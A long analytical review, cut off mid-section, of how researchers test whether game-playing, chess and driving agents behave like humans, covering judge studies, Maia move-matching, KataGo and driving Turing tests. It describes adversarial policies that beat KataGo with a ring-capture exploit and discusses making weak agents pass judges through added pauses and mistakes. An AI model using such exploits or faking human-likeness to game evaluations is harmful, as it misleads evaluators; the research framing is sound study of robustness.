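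The judges correctly identified LLAMIA in 39% of trials and LLAMIA-Verb in 72%. Their usual complaint about LLAMIA-Verb's style was that its moves "felt too consistent" or that it never played a dubious one. They couldn't name a particular clue in 38% of cases for LLAMIA, compared with 5% for LLAMIA-Verb.

Harini and colleagues claim that LLAMIA developed its human-like habits without training on human moves. But by their own account, part of the training used 500,000 positions from human games and rewarded the model for matching the moves that people had played. The result is therefore not evidence that a human style can appear without human examples. The comparison with LLAMIA-Verb is less affected, because both versions had the same training rewards.

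A perfect imitation would be detected 50% of the time, so a detection rate of 39% is not a better result. If the true rate is 39%, the judges could see a difference but misinterpreted it, and reversing their answers would have made them right 61% of the time. They may have expected a bot to play more cautiously or more accurately than LLAMIA does, and so mistaken the human for the bot when the human played that way. The screening may have contributed, because it selected people who could spot Stockfish, Maia and a weaker engine, and LLAMIA may lack the habits that give those programs away.

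LLAMIA's rate may also be below 50% by chance. Twelve judges with ten replays each made about 120 judgments, divided among LLAMIA, LLAMIA-Verb and games between people. Harini and colleagues don't report the split. If LLAMIA and LLAMIA-Verb received 40 judgments each, the 95% intervals would run from about 24% to 54% for LLAMIA and from 58% to 86% for LLAMIA-Verb. As with GameNGen's raters, the judgments were not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

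The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that LLAMIA-Verb was easier to spot, but not that LLAMIA seems more human than people do. Its 12 judges were all members of university chess clubs, and other strong players might judge LLAMIA differently. The study also doesn't show whether LLAMIA would remain hard to detect over a whole game.

### Looking human without playing well

Milani and colleagues made an agent pass as human by identifying what gave the older agents away and penalising it, without making the agent better at reaching the goal. A developer could do much the same for a weak agent by smoothing its turns, adding a pause before difficult decisions, or having it make an occasional human-looking mistake. Wells, in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects*, reports a related experiment in which researchers had a robot imitate the natural variability of human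 behaviour.

An agent can also fail the test by playing too well. An agent with perfect aim will probably fail, as will a chess program that never makes a doubtful move. Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (2012) reports that researchers attributed the BotPrize winners' success to their imperfect play. When judges treat strength as evidence of a machine, a developer can improve an agent's score by making it play worse. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that an agent plays badly.

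Researchers could check how much the judges rely on such cues by adding a deliberately weak agent with the same smooth turns, pauses and mistakes as the agent under test. If judges also took the weak agent for a person, their verdicts would be weak evidence of skill. Researchers could also add exceptionally strong human players. If judges often took them for machines, an agent might fail the test only because it played too well.

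Letting judges interfere with the agent would also help. Milani and colleagues suggest interrupting an agent's intended path, which would show whether it can find another route. But in earlier studies that built judging into the game, verdicts were unreliable because some players concentrated on winning and others on judging. A researcher could avoid this by having one person obstruct the agent and others judge the recording.

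Rautureau and Piette consider existing measures of human-likeness imprecise and prone to false positives. They plan to have judges rate qualities such as aggressiveness, tactical depth and the use of traps, and compare agents' ratings with those given to people. This would show where an agent differs from human players, which a single verdict can't do. Match results would still measure the agent's strength better.

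### When seeming human is the goal

A game studio may not mind that its opponents look human because of added pauses and mistakes, since it usually wants players to enjoy the match. Milani and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred more human-like opponents. In the LLAMIA study, 68% of participants said they enjoyed the games with LLAMIA, compared with 44% for LLAMIA-Verb. But these ratings are hard to interpret because the participants watched replays instead of playing.

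Acting like a person can be part of being a good teammate. Milani and colleagues point out that agents strong enough to defeat world champions behaved so unusually that teams of people and agents were far less successful. Even a skilled agent may be a poor teammate if people can't predict its next move. Judges can't test this by watching short clips, but a developer can put the agent on a team with people and count how often the team wins.

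Developers also want agents to test games before people do. These agents need to have the same difficulties as customers. A superhuman agent that never gets lost would miss a confusing corridor, and an agent that looks human in a ten-second clip might miss it too. The developer should compare where the agent and real players get stuck, which requires human players but no judges. Rautureau and Piette want agents for a similar use in board games, including ancient ones whose rules survive only in part. The agents would need to play plausibly, with human limits and motives other than winning.

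The kind of human-likeness an agent needs also depends on its job. Players of action games often strafe, moving sideways to gain a tactical advantage, which people don't do when walking through a real town. Strafing therefore makes an agent that playtests a game more realistic, but it makes an agent playing a village shopkeeper less realistic.

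## Comparing human-like moves with playing strength in chess and Go

LLAMIA's judges often couldn't say why they had reached a verdict. In chess, researchers can measure human-likeness without judges, because websites keep records of huge numbers of games between people. They take a position from one of these games, let a program choose a move, and check whether the person made the same move. The program's match rate is the share of positions in which the two agree. This is an open-loop test, since the next position comes from the recorded game whatever the program chose.

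Chess also has a good measure of playing strength. A player's rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the points. Researchers can therefore compare how human-like a program's moves are with how well it plays.

### Maia and the weakened engines

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) drew 10,000 games from Lichess, a free chess site, for each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900. They left out each player's first five moves, which many people memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

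The first engine tested was Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time. Chess sites weaken Stockfish for ordinary players by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. Fifteen versions with different limits chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players. An engine weakened this way can therefore lose as often as a beginner while making different mistakes.

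Leela, an open-source chess program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by self-play. Its best version chose the same move as the human player 46% of the time, but each version matched players in all the rating bands about equally well.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by training AlphaZero's type of network on human games. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from one rating band, to predict the player's next move. AlphaZero also uses a tree search to explore the moves that might follow before it chooses one. Maia doesn't search and plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Adding a small search lowered the rate at which Maia matched human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search rejected mistakes that people make.

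Maia's match rates peaked near the band each version had learned from. The version trained on 1100-rated players did best on players rated 1200 to 1299, at 50.8%, and the version trained on 1900-rated players did best on its own band, at 52.9%. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, found the same pattern when they tested the programs on new games:

| Program | Match with lower-rated players | Match with middle-rated players | Match with top-rated players |
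|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |

The peak in Maia's accuracy is better evidence of human-likeness than having the same rating as human players would be. A program could earn a rating of 1100 by playing perfectly for most of the game and then giving away its queen, which few people rated 1100 do. To match the moves of 1100-rated players more often than those of stronger players, it has to choose moves typical of that level. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did in almost every comparison.

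The versions trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players still choose the same move in 65% of positions, so the peaks depend on the other 35%.

### What a 50% match rate means

Half may sound like a poor score, but players with the same rating often disagree. Suppose that 100 players rated 1500 reach the same position, and 50 of them choose move A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C. A program that sees only the position and the rating can't do better than to choose A every time, which matches 50% of the players. The chance that two of these players, picked at random, agree with each other is about

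$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38.$$

So the highest possible match rate in this position is 50%, which is higher than the rate at which people match one another. A program that chose A, B and C as often as people do would imitate people more faithfully, but it would match their moves only 38% of the time.

The match rate also doesn't determine playing strength. If C loses the queen, one player in five makes that mistake here, and the program that always chooses A never does. It may therefore be stronger than the players it imitates, which could explain why most versions of Maia best matched the moves of players slightly above their own band. Another program could also have a match rate of 50% but lose nearly every game, because it plays a disastrous move whenever it doesn't match the person.

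A program could get much of its average score from positions where almost everyone makes the same move, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg checked this by grouping positions according to how much better the best move was than the second best. Both Maia and Leela did better when there was only one good move, but Maia's lead over Leela was roughly the same throughout, so it doesn't come only from obvious moves.

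A match rate of 50% is still far above chance. A chess player has over 30 legal moves on average, so random choice would match about 3% of the time. Leela is a tougher comparison because its match rate shows how often a program picks the human move just by playing well. For the lower-rated players in the table, the appropriate Maia's match rate is more than 11 percentage points higher than Leela's.

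*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises match rates for missing the natural variability of human choices. Perplexity, which uses the probabilities that a program gives to the moves people made, partly meets this objection:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the program gave to the human's move in position $i$, and lower is better. In the example, a program that gives A, B and C their true probabilities has a perplexity of 2.8. One that gives A 98% and the others 1% each has a perplexity of 10.1, although both programs match 50% of the time.

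### One network for every rating

Because the original Maia used nine separate networks, one version might find the right move, the next might blunder, and the one after that might find the right move again. People generally improve more steadily. Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one, called Maia-2, which receives the ratings of the player and the opponent as inputs. The probability of the correct move rose with each step up in rating in 27% of a sample of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for Maia. Maia-2's average match rate was 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best single version of Maia, and its perplexity was 4.07, down from a previous best of 4.67.

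*Playing Dumb* (2026) changed Maia-2's rating setting while keeping its weights and the chess position the same. If the network blunders at a setting of 1100 but finds the right move at 2000, the blunder is a failure of performance rather than competence, as cognitive scientists use those terms. Judging what such a network can do from its play at the lowest setting would therefore be a mistake.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer* and tested it on 884,049 positions from games played in 2022, before the period covered by its training games. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia-2 had scored 53.25% on its own test set, so match rates from different test sets aren't comparable.

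Part of the improvement comes from giving the network the seven previous positions. People carry out plans over several moves, so their earlier moves help to predict the next one, even though the best move depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as those on castling and repetition. GPT-3.5, a general language model that also received the earlier moves, scored 53.7% on the same test, ahead of Maia-2.

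Search can help a model predict human moves if designers adapt it to that task. Allie, the previous record holder, matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it. The gain is tiny, but it shows that Maia's drop in accuracy with search isn't universal.

Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's network design to strengthen Leela. They trained this version on Leela's own games instead of human ones. It added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The same design can therefore closely imitate ordinary players or form part of a superhuman engine, depending on the games it learns from.

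Time pressure affects people's moves too. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) introduced a network that receives information about the players' clocks. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points when the player had very little time left. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points, so most of that lead depended on it. The comparison puts Maia-3 at a disadvantage, because it was trained on moderately fast games with the last-minute scrambles removed. The new network still led when tested on similar data, but by less than half as much as on the full set. Leaving out rushed moves, as most of these studies do, makes people look more predictable than they are.

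### Predicting one particular player

Matching 1500-rated players in general is easier than imitating one of them. An older method retrained Maia on a single person's games, but it needed about 5,000 games, which would take roughly 1,000 hours to play. Retraining on 1,000 games made Maia's predictions worse.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games with a system called Maia4All. They first trained Maia-2 further on games by players who had played a great many, so that it learned a separate set of numbers describing each player's habits. For a new player, a second network finds people in this group with a similar style and averages their numbers. Training then adjusts only this average to fit the new player's games. With 20 games, Maia4All matched 53.2% of the new players' moves, compared with 51.4% for ordinary Maia-2.

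The strength of such a result depends on what the researchers kept out of training. If they hold out random positions, the training data may contain the position one move earlier in the same game, so success shows little more than that the program can fill gaps in games it has partly seen. Holding out whole games is better, but the same players, with their favourite openings, may still appear in both the training and test data. To show that a program can predict 1500-rated players who are absent from its training data, researchers have to hold out all of those players' games. A claim about one person's style has to be tested on that person's later games, because a habit that lasted only a week would also help to predict other games from the same week.

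Tang and colleagues tested Maia4All on 110 players outside the original group. They trained it on each player's first games of 2023 and scored it on the last 2,048 positions the player faced that year. The gain therefore reflects habits that lasted for some time. It amounts to about 36 more matched moves in 2,048 positions, or less than one per game.

Tang and colleagues argue that a gain of about 2 points is significant because even the same player won't always repeat a choice, which keeps the highest possible score far below 100%. They also call it comparable to the older method's gain with 5,000 games. However, *Matilda* (2026) reports a gain of 4 to 5 points for the older method, so Maia4All may need far less data but also gain less.

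The network that compares styles picked the right person out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games, although it had trained on all the candidates. Players can be this recognisable even though knowing a player's identity adds less than 2 points to the match rate, because slight preferences add up over 800 positions even if they rarely change which move is most likely. Researchers could test whether Maia4All learned personal habits by swapping the numbers of two equally rated players and seeing whether its match rate falls, much as they shuffled the clock times.

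### Human biases in unfamiliar positions

All of these tests use positions from human games. Maia Chess, the project's website, claims that Maia "exhibits common human biases", and a program that has learned such biases should also show them in positions that don't come from human games.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, checked this by teaming the 1900-rated version of Maia with Leela against Stockfish. When Maia and Leela suggested different moves, the team played one of the two at random, so Leela's moves could take the game into positions unlike those in Maia's training data. The researchers collected 10,000 of these disagreements and looked for biases that a book on "invisible" chess moves attributes to people.

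Maia showed most of the biases. It suggested more captures and checks than Leela, castled more often, and preferred to move knights, bishops and queens, as chess clubs teach. It also made fewer moves on the edges of the board. But it suggested backward moves, which people tend to overlook, at least as often as Leela did.

This doesn't show that Maia lacks the bias. The book describes people missing good backward moves, whereas Shoresh and Loewenstein counted all backward moves. They also compared Maia with Leela, which might avoid such moves for unrelated reasons. A better test would give people and Maia the same positions, some with a winning retreat and others with an equally good advance, and count how often each misses the retreat.

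The same experiment shows how different two players of similar strength can be. Against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win, Maia scored 40% on its own and a version of Leela scored 35%. The researchers then trained a third network to select which of the two should move, based on the board position and without access to their suggested moves. Together they scored 54%, so Maia and Leela must have been good in different positions.

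### How a poor player beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that the opponent can't capture is alive, and beginners practise judging which groups are alive.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo would respond to any position, but it couldn't see KataGo's weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

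An early version of the adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon under a scoring rule used in computer Go. Because that win could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers blocked the trick and trained another adversary. The new one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to rescue the ring, and the adversary captures all of it.

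When KataGo played without searching ahead, the adversary won all 1,048 games. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 possible continuations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Under the usual rating formula, its 95.7% score against KataGo would put it about 540 points above KataGo. That rating would be far too high, because the formula assumes that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will also beat the third, which isn't true of the adversary, KataGo and human amateurs.

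A human expert also learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. A beginner might not be able to do the same, since luring KataGo into a ring takes some skill. Defending against the method is easier. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily teach novices how to do it.

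### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its self-play training in December 2022, and the program soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried their own defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds.

| Version of KataGo | New adversary's method | Continuations KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins |
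|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

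The defences helped somewhat. The version in the last two rows had learned to beat every earlier adversary in the series, and it lost less often when it searched more. But training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might have trouble following a large ring. They trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only copies of itself. It may never face an opponent that exploits how it judges groups, in which case training would not correct the flaw.

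### A missing concept or a rare blind spot

Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo lacks a concept that amateurs easily learn. On this reading, KataGo never learned what makes a group alive, only rules of thumb that work for the groups it usually meets. The failed defences support this. KataGo learned to deal with one kind of ring and then lost to the next, although people found rings of different sizes, locations and contents about equally easy to handle.

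The other reading is that KataGo understands Go very well but has a rare blind spot. It beats professionals in ordinary games, where the fatal rings hardly ever occur. If one arose in every 10,000 games, a series of 1,000 games would have only about a 10% chance of containing any, whereas the adversary tries to create one in every game. Human players have blind spots too, and people still consider chess masters to understand the game even though they sometimes overlook a retreat.

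The evidence favours the view that KataGo lacks the general concept, at least for rings, rather than failing to apply it in time. More search does reduce its losses, but 10 million continuations per move should have been enough if time were the only problem. What it learns about one ring also carries over poorly to another, which is hard to explain if it already has the general concept. KataGo must still evaluate ordinary groups well, since its results against professionals would otherwise be impossible.

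The adversary uses only legal moves on a normal board, so beating it is part of playing Go. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games has little reason to worry about rings, but someone who relies on it against an opponent free to study its weaknesses has reason to. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Testing a later one would require training new adversaries against it, because versions that beat old adversaries have repeatedly lost to new ones.

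## Testing with passengers and other road users whether a car drives like a person

A car's decisions are harder to score than a chess program's because a driver has no list of legal moves to choose from. Researchers can still ask passengers and nearby road users whether a human or a machine is driving, just as they have asked people whether a human or a machine was playing a game.

These judges notice different things depending on where they are. A passenger feels the car accelerate, brake and sway. A driver following behind feels none of this and may see only one manoeuvre. A driver who has to merge into traffic alongside the car can speed up or refuse to give way and see how it responds, much as Turing's interrogator could choose the next question.

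### From the passenger seat

In one experiment on real roads, 69 people rode in a self-driving car while either a human or an AI drove, then judged which had been driving. They detected the AI more often than they would have by guessing, so it failed the test. When the human drove, their judgments were about as accurate as guessing.

The two results have to be read together. Suppose, to use invented figures, that passengers answer "AI" after 65% of the AI's rides and 50% of the human's. They can then tell the two apart slightly (d′ of about 0.39). But passengers who noticed no difference and were just suspicious might answer "AI" 65% of the time whoever drove, detecting the AI just as often but recognising the human only 35% of the time. The near-chance result for the human driver therefore suggests that passengers noticed something real about the AI. It also means that a human driver convinced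 them only about half the time, so a developer shouldn't expect a perfect imitation to do better.

To explain the judgments, the researchers built a model that uses a pre-trained language model and signal detection theory, the theory behind d′. It treats the size of the change in a passenger's emotions, from before the study to after each stage of the ride, as the strength of a signal. Passengers whose emotions changed more were more likely to consider the driver human.

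This makes the judgments a poor guide to driving ability. A frightening ride can change a passenger's mood as much as a pleasant one, and a car that drives so smoothly that its passenger feels nothing may seem like a machine. Passengers' belief that a person is driving may also affect their reaction to the ride, rather than result from it.

*Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?* (Carteni, 2022) tested driving actions separately. Interviewers in Italy asked 546 passengers, who couldn't see the driver, whether the human or the software had just braked, accelerated or kept the car in its lane. The cars had Level 2 automation, in which software controls steering and speed while a human supervises. Passengers mostly did no better than guessing, but they were right 62% to 69% of the time about moderate braking and about lane keeping above 100 km/h in heavy traffic. A study that tests many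 combinations will probably find a few such differences by chance, and Carteni presents the findings as needing confirmation. Even so, they give engineers specific actions to investigate, which a single average wouldn't.

Passengers can also notice when a network has copied human driving imperfectly. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues had 24 people ride with three drivers along about five miles of country and village roads, in a simulator that moves so that riders feel the car's motion. Two of the drivers were replays of real people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive. The third, Turner, was a neural network that had learned from ten people's driving to choose a speed and a rate of turn.

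The participants found both replays more comfortable and more natural than Turner. Peng and colleagues conclude that people could distinguish human-like from machine-like controllers, but they never asked participants to identify the driver. They also defined "natural" as closest to the participant's own driving, so a ride could feel human and still get a low score for naturalness. The comparison favoured the human drivers, because the researchers had picked typical recordings and checked them for odd manoeuvres.

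### From the car behind

For *Turing in the Driver's Seat* (2020), Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues filmed a Tesla Model S from behind as it changed lanes on English motorways and dual carriageways. A human driver made the lane change in half of the 60 five-second clips, and the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot made it in the other half. 769 people classified the clips online.

They got 17,280 of 34,325 right, or 50.3%. They answered "Autopilot" for 50.2% of the clips in which it was driving and 49.5% of those in which it wasn't. The 95% interval is narrow, from 49.8% to 50.9%, whereas GameNGen's 150 later judgments were too few to show that people couldn't tell the difference. The researchers' description of the lane changes as "virtually indistinguishable" is fair for these clips.

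The clips show only one model of car, though, and only successful lane changes.

The human driver also did part of Autopilot's work, choosing when to start each automated lane change by moving the indicator stalk. Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate that the movement between lanes takes 1.5 seconds, but that looking around and judging the traffic brings the total to 6.6 seconds. The clips therefore tested whether Autopilot could steer like a person after a person had decided when to go. They are much weaker evidence that it could choose a safe gap.

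### Sharing a virtual motorway

In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026) let the judges interact with the car. They linked two driving simulators in separate rooms so that a participant shared a motorway with a car driven by either a person in the other room or a computer model called i4Driving. The other car merged from a slip road, overtook a truck in front of the participant, or had to swap lanes with the participant before the motorway divided.

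Thirty people each made six drives and met the other car three times per drive. The human drove that car in three of the drives, and the model drove it in the other three. Participants described the car's behaviour aloud as they drove. After each drive, they rated it from 1 to 7 for predictability, safety, aggressiveness and how realistic it was compared with a human driver.

i4Driving is a hand-built driver model. Its rules determine when a car wants to change lanes and how it follows the car ahead. Other rules make it respond to social pressure from nearby drivers and give it slow or mistaken perceptions when it has too much to attend to. Its purpose is to supply simulated traffic for testing automated vehicles.

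Participants rated i4Driving as less realistic and less predictable than the human in all three situations, and their comments show some of the reasons. Half of them saw the car fail to merge, then carry on along the hard shoulder or vanish. This happened when they accelerated to stop it cutting in, which someone watching a recording couldn't have done. The model looks for a gap by following a car in the next lane, ignores vehicles behind, and has no rule for failing to merge.

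Other complaints had more to do with the experiment. In the overtaking situation, 26 of the 30 participants mentioned hard acceleration or speeding, but the car had limited time to catch the truck. Eight said the car ignored their turn signal, which the simulator never sent to the model. A better experiment might therefore have made i4Driving look more human without any change to its rules.

### What 67% accuracy means

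Tang and colleagues conclude that participants "could not reliably distinguish" the model from a human, because participants' accuracy was only 0.673. The researchers counted realism ratings of 1 to 3 as "model" and 5 to 7 as "human", and left out ratings of 4. That left verdicts on 156 of the 180 drives, and 105 were right. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 60% to 75%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so people could tell the difference.

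Each participant made several judgments, so the 156 judgments are not independent, but even if they held only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would run from just over 50% to 84%. A third of the verdicts were wrong, so the researchers' conclusion is defensible if "reliably" means judging nearly every drive correctly, but not on a looser reading. That claim is much weaker than saying the model passes for human.

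The published table of verdicts also appears to have its rows and columns swapped. As printed, it contains 108 drives by the human, but 30 participants with three such drives each make only 90. Swapping them back gives possible totals:

| Who was driving | Rated realistic | Rated unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 | 11 |
| i4Driving | 40 | 37 |

The corrected reading leaves the overall accuracy unchanged but changes the explanation. Tang and colleagues report that participants frequently judged the human's driving unrealistic. On the corrected reading, participants rarely did so, and most of their errors came from accepting the model as realistic. They judged the human realistic in 86% of these drives and the model in 52%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, compared with a highest value of 0.36 for GameNGen's raters.

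These figures don't show how well participants would have done if asked directly who was driving. The researchers told them that a computer controlled every car, so they may have given a low rating because the simulation seemed poor rather than because the driving seemed unlike a person's.

*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which one person drove straight through an intersection while a second car, controlled by either another person or a system based on a large language model, turned left. The first driver then said which had controlled the second car and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper calls the system's human-likeness "already quite close to that of real human drivers". But one crossing shows the driver little beyond who went first and how smoothly, so the claim shouldn't extend to driving in general.

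### Learned drivers and hand-built models

A judgment that a car does or doesn't drive like a person means something different for a hand-built model than for a learned policy. When participants saw the hand-built model i4Driving run out of road, its developers could trace the fault to a rule that doesn't account for vehicles behind the car. When its driving does look human, this suggests that its rules capture something about how people drive.

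Networks such as Turner are trained on human driving, so if one seems human on similar roads, this shows only that the training worked there. Turner's low ratings are more informative, because passengers still felt a difference even though it had learned to imitate people's speed and turning. This may be because passengers easily feel small corrections that barely affect the car's path.

Self-driving cars often mix learned and hand-written parts. Stanton and colleagues don't say how much of Autopilot's lane-changing was learned, so their result can't support a claim about imitation learning. The same caution applies to the Italian cars.

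### Hazards, long drives and reasons

These studies mainly cover ordinary driving, but rare, dangerous situations matter most for safety. Tang and colleagues' participants had 540 encounters with the other car. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 such encounters, the chance of seeing at least one in the study is about 5%.

In 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) cites the incident as a case where a human would probably have stopped. A car could change lanes thousands of times exactly as a person would and still fail to stop after hitting someone.

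Researchers can create hazards on purpose. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) had 51 people with transport-related backgrounds rate 12 videos of cars and pedestrians trying to avoid a collision. Seven were excluded for inattentive or biased answers, and there was good agreement among the other 44 about which videos were realistic. Such ratings help with testing simulated traffic, but they don't show whether a reaction is safe. People sometimes brake too late, and a driving system that copied them would be realistic but unsafe.

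The tests are also short. Owners of cars with driver assistance see far more of how their cars drive. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system recalled personally driving about one mile of a 600-mile trip. Another said that it "drives better than a human", except when someone nearby does something silly. That is a large exception, because coping with other people's mistakes is a big part of driving. A long trip can reveal habits that a five-second clip can't, but it may not include any rare hazards.

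A judge also can't see why the car acted. A car that slows at a crossing because it has noticed a child looks the same from behind as one that slows because the car ahead did. A tester can distinguish them by removing the car ahead and checking whether the policy still slows, just as covering the dashboard light would show that de Haan's hypothetical network relies on it.

People attribute reasons to a car's movements. A Tesla user in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) described the car at complicated intersections as "trying to figure out which way to go". This may describe how the car moved well, but software switching between two routes with nearly equal scores could produce the same movement.

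### Whether a car should drive like a person

The main argument for human-like driving is that people already know how to predict one another. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers shared a simulated road with automated and human-driven cars. Some complained of abrupt speed changes, and one said an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Every participant reported changing their driving in response. Some sped up to get in front, which could make an awkward merge more dangerous.

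Too much caution also causes problems. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal's Katherine Bindley that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) gives the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. A human would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do too. One regular passenger used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck, but no longer does.

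The same article reports that police in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn, and that another startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. It also includes a second-hand report of a car rolling slowly through a stop sign, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. These anecdotes don't show why the cars acted as they did or whether they learned such habits from people. Crash records are much better evidence of whether the cars have become more dangerous.

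One San Franciscan admitted to Bindley that she rolled through stop signs herself, but only when it was safe, and she didn't fully trust a Waymo to judge that. Her distinction is a good one, because a driving policy can learn to roll through stop signs without learning to check that the side street is clear.

Human-likeness can also make people too forgiving. A Waymo passenger in Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024) excused a car that signalled left and then didn't turn, because human drivers often do similar things. A false signal still misleads a driver waiting to pull out, even though human drivers give them too. A participant in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* thought that Tesla's aggressive setting drove more like a human because people "roll through stop signs all the time".

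Passengers may not want a car that drives exactly like a person. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. On a scale of aggressiveness from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the car's. Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference among those who trusted the technology. They take this as evidence that these people want a car that drives as they do, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The survey also measured what people expect to like, which may change once they are in the car.

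Studies of actual rides have found similar results. Peng and colleagues found that participants were more comfortable with the defensive human style than the aggressive one, especially on difficult roads. They also cite earlier work in which people thought a car more competent when it followed the centre of its lane precisely than when it drifted, as human drivers do. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports a trial in which 43 people rode around a mock town centre in vehicles that drove either with full machine efficiency or like an average human. Trust differed only marginally between the two styles, and the researchers suggested blending them. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers valued consistent, attentive driving even though it differed from a human driver's.

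A developer can copy some human driving habits and reject others. Leaving a familiar gap and braking gradually help other people predict what the car will do, but rolling stops and failing to signal don't. Going round a delivery truck is harder to classify because it breaks one rule to avoid breaking another, and the right choice depends on whether the opposite lane is clear.

If predictability is the goal, researchers should measure it directly. They could show drivers a video filmed from the car behind, pause it just before a manoeuvre, ask what the car ahead will do next, and count the wrong answers. A car that always signals and comes to a full stop might be easier to predict than one driven by a person, even if its full stops revealed that a machine was driving.

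## Scoring simulated drivers against recorded human traffic

Passengers and other drivers can judge only a few rides each. Comparing a model with recorded traffic takes less effort. The model drives from the same starting point as real people, and a program calculates how closely its driving matches theirs. The best-known measure of this kind comes from a public contest, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*.

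The contest is for simulated traffic. Replayed recordings make other drivers look too aggressive, because a recorded car never gives way. Simple rules tend to make them too accommodating. Montali and colleagues, all at Waymo, wanted something in between. They call simulated traffic realistic if each kind of human behaviour is as common in it as on real roads.

### From one second of traffic to a score

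Each scene consists of a map, the traffic lights, and boxes that represent vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded movement and has to continue the scene 32 times, each time simulating up to 128 road users for eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The test is closed-loop, so the model is supposed to use the updated scene before every step. Waymo scores the 32 rollouts against the rest of the recording, which it keeps hidden.

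The score compares nine features of the traffic, in three groups:

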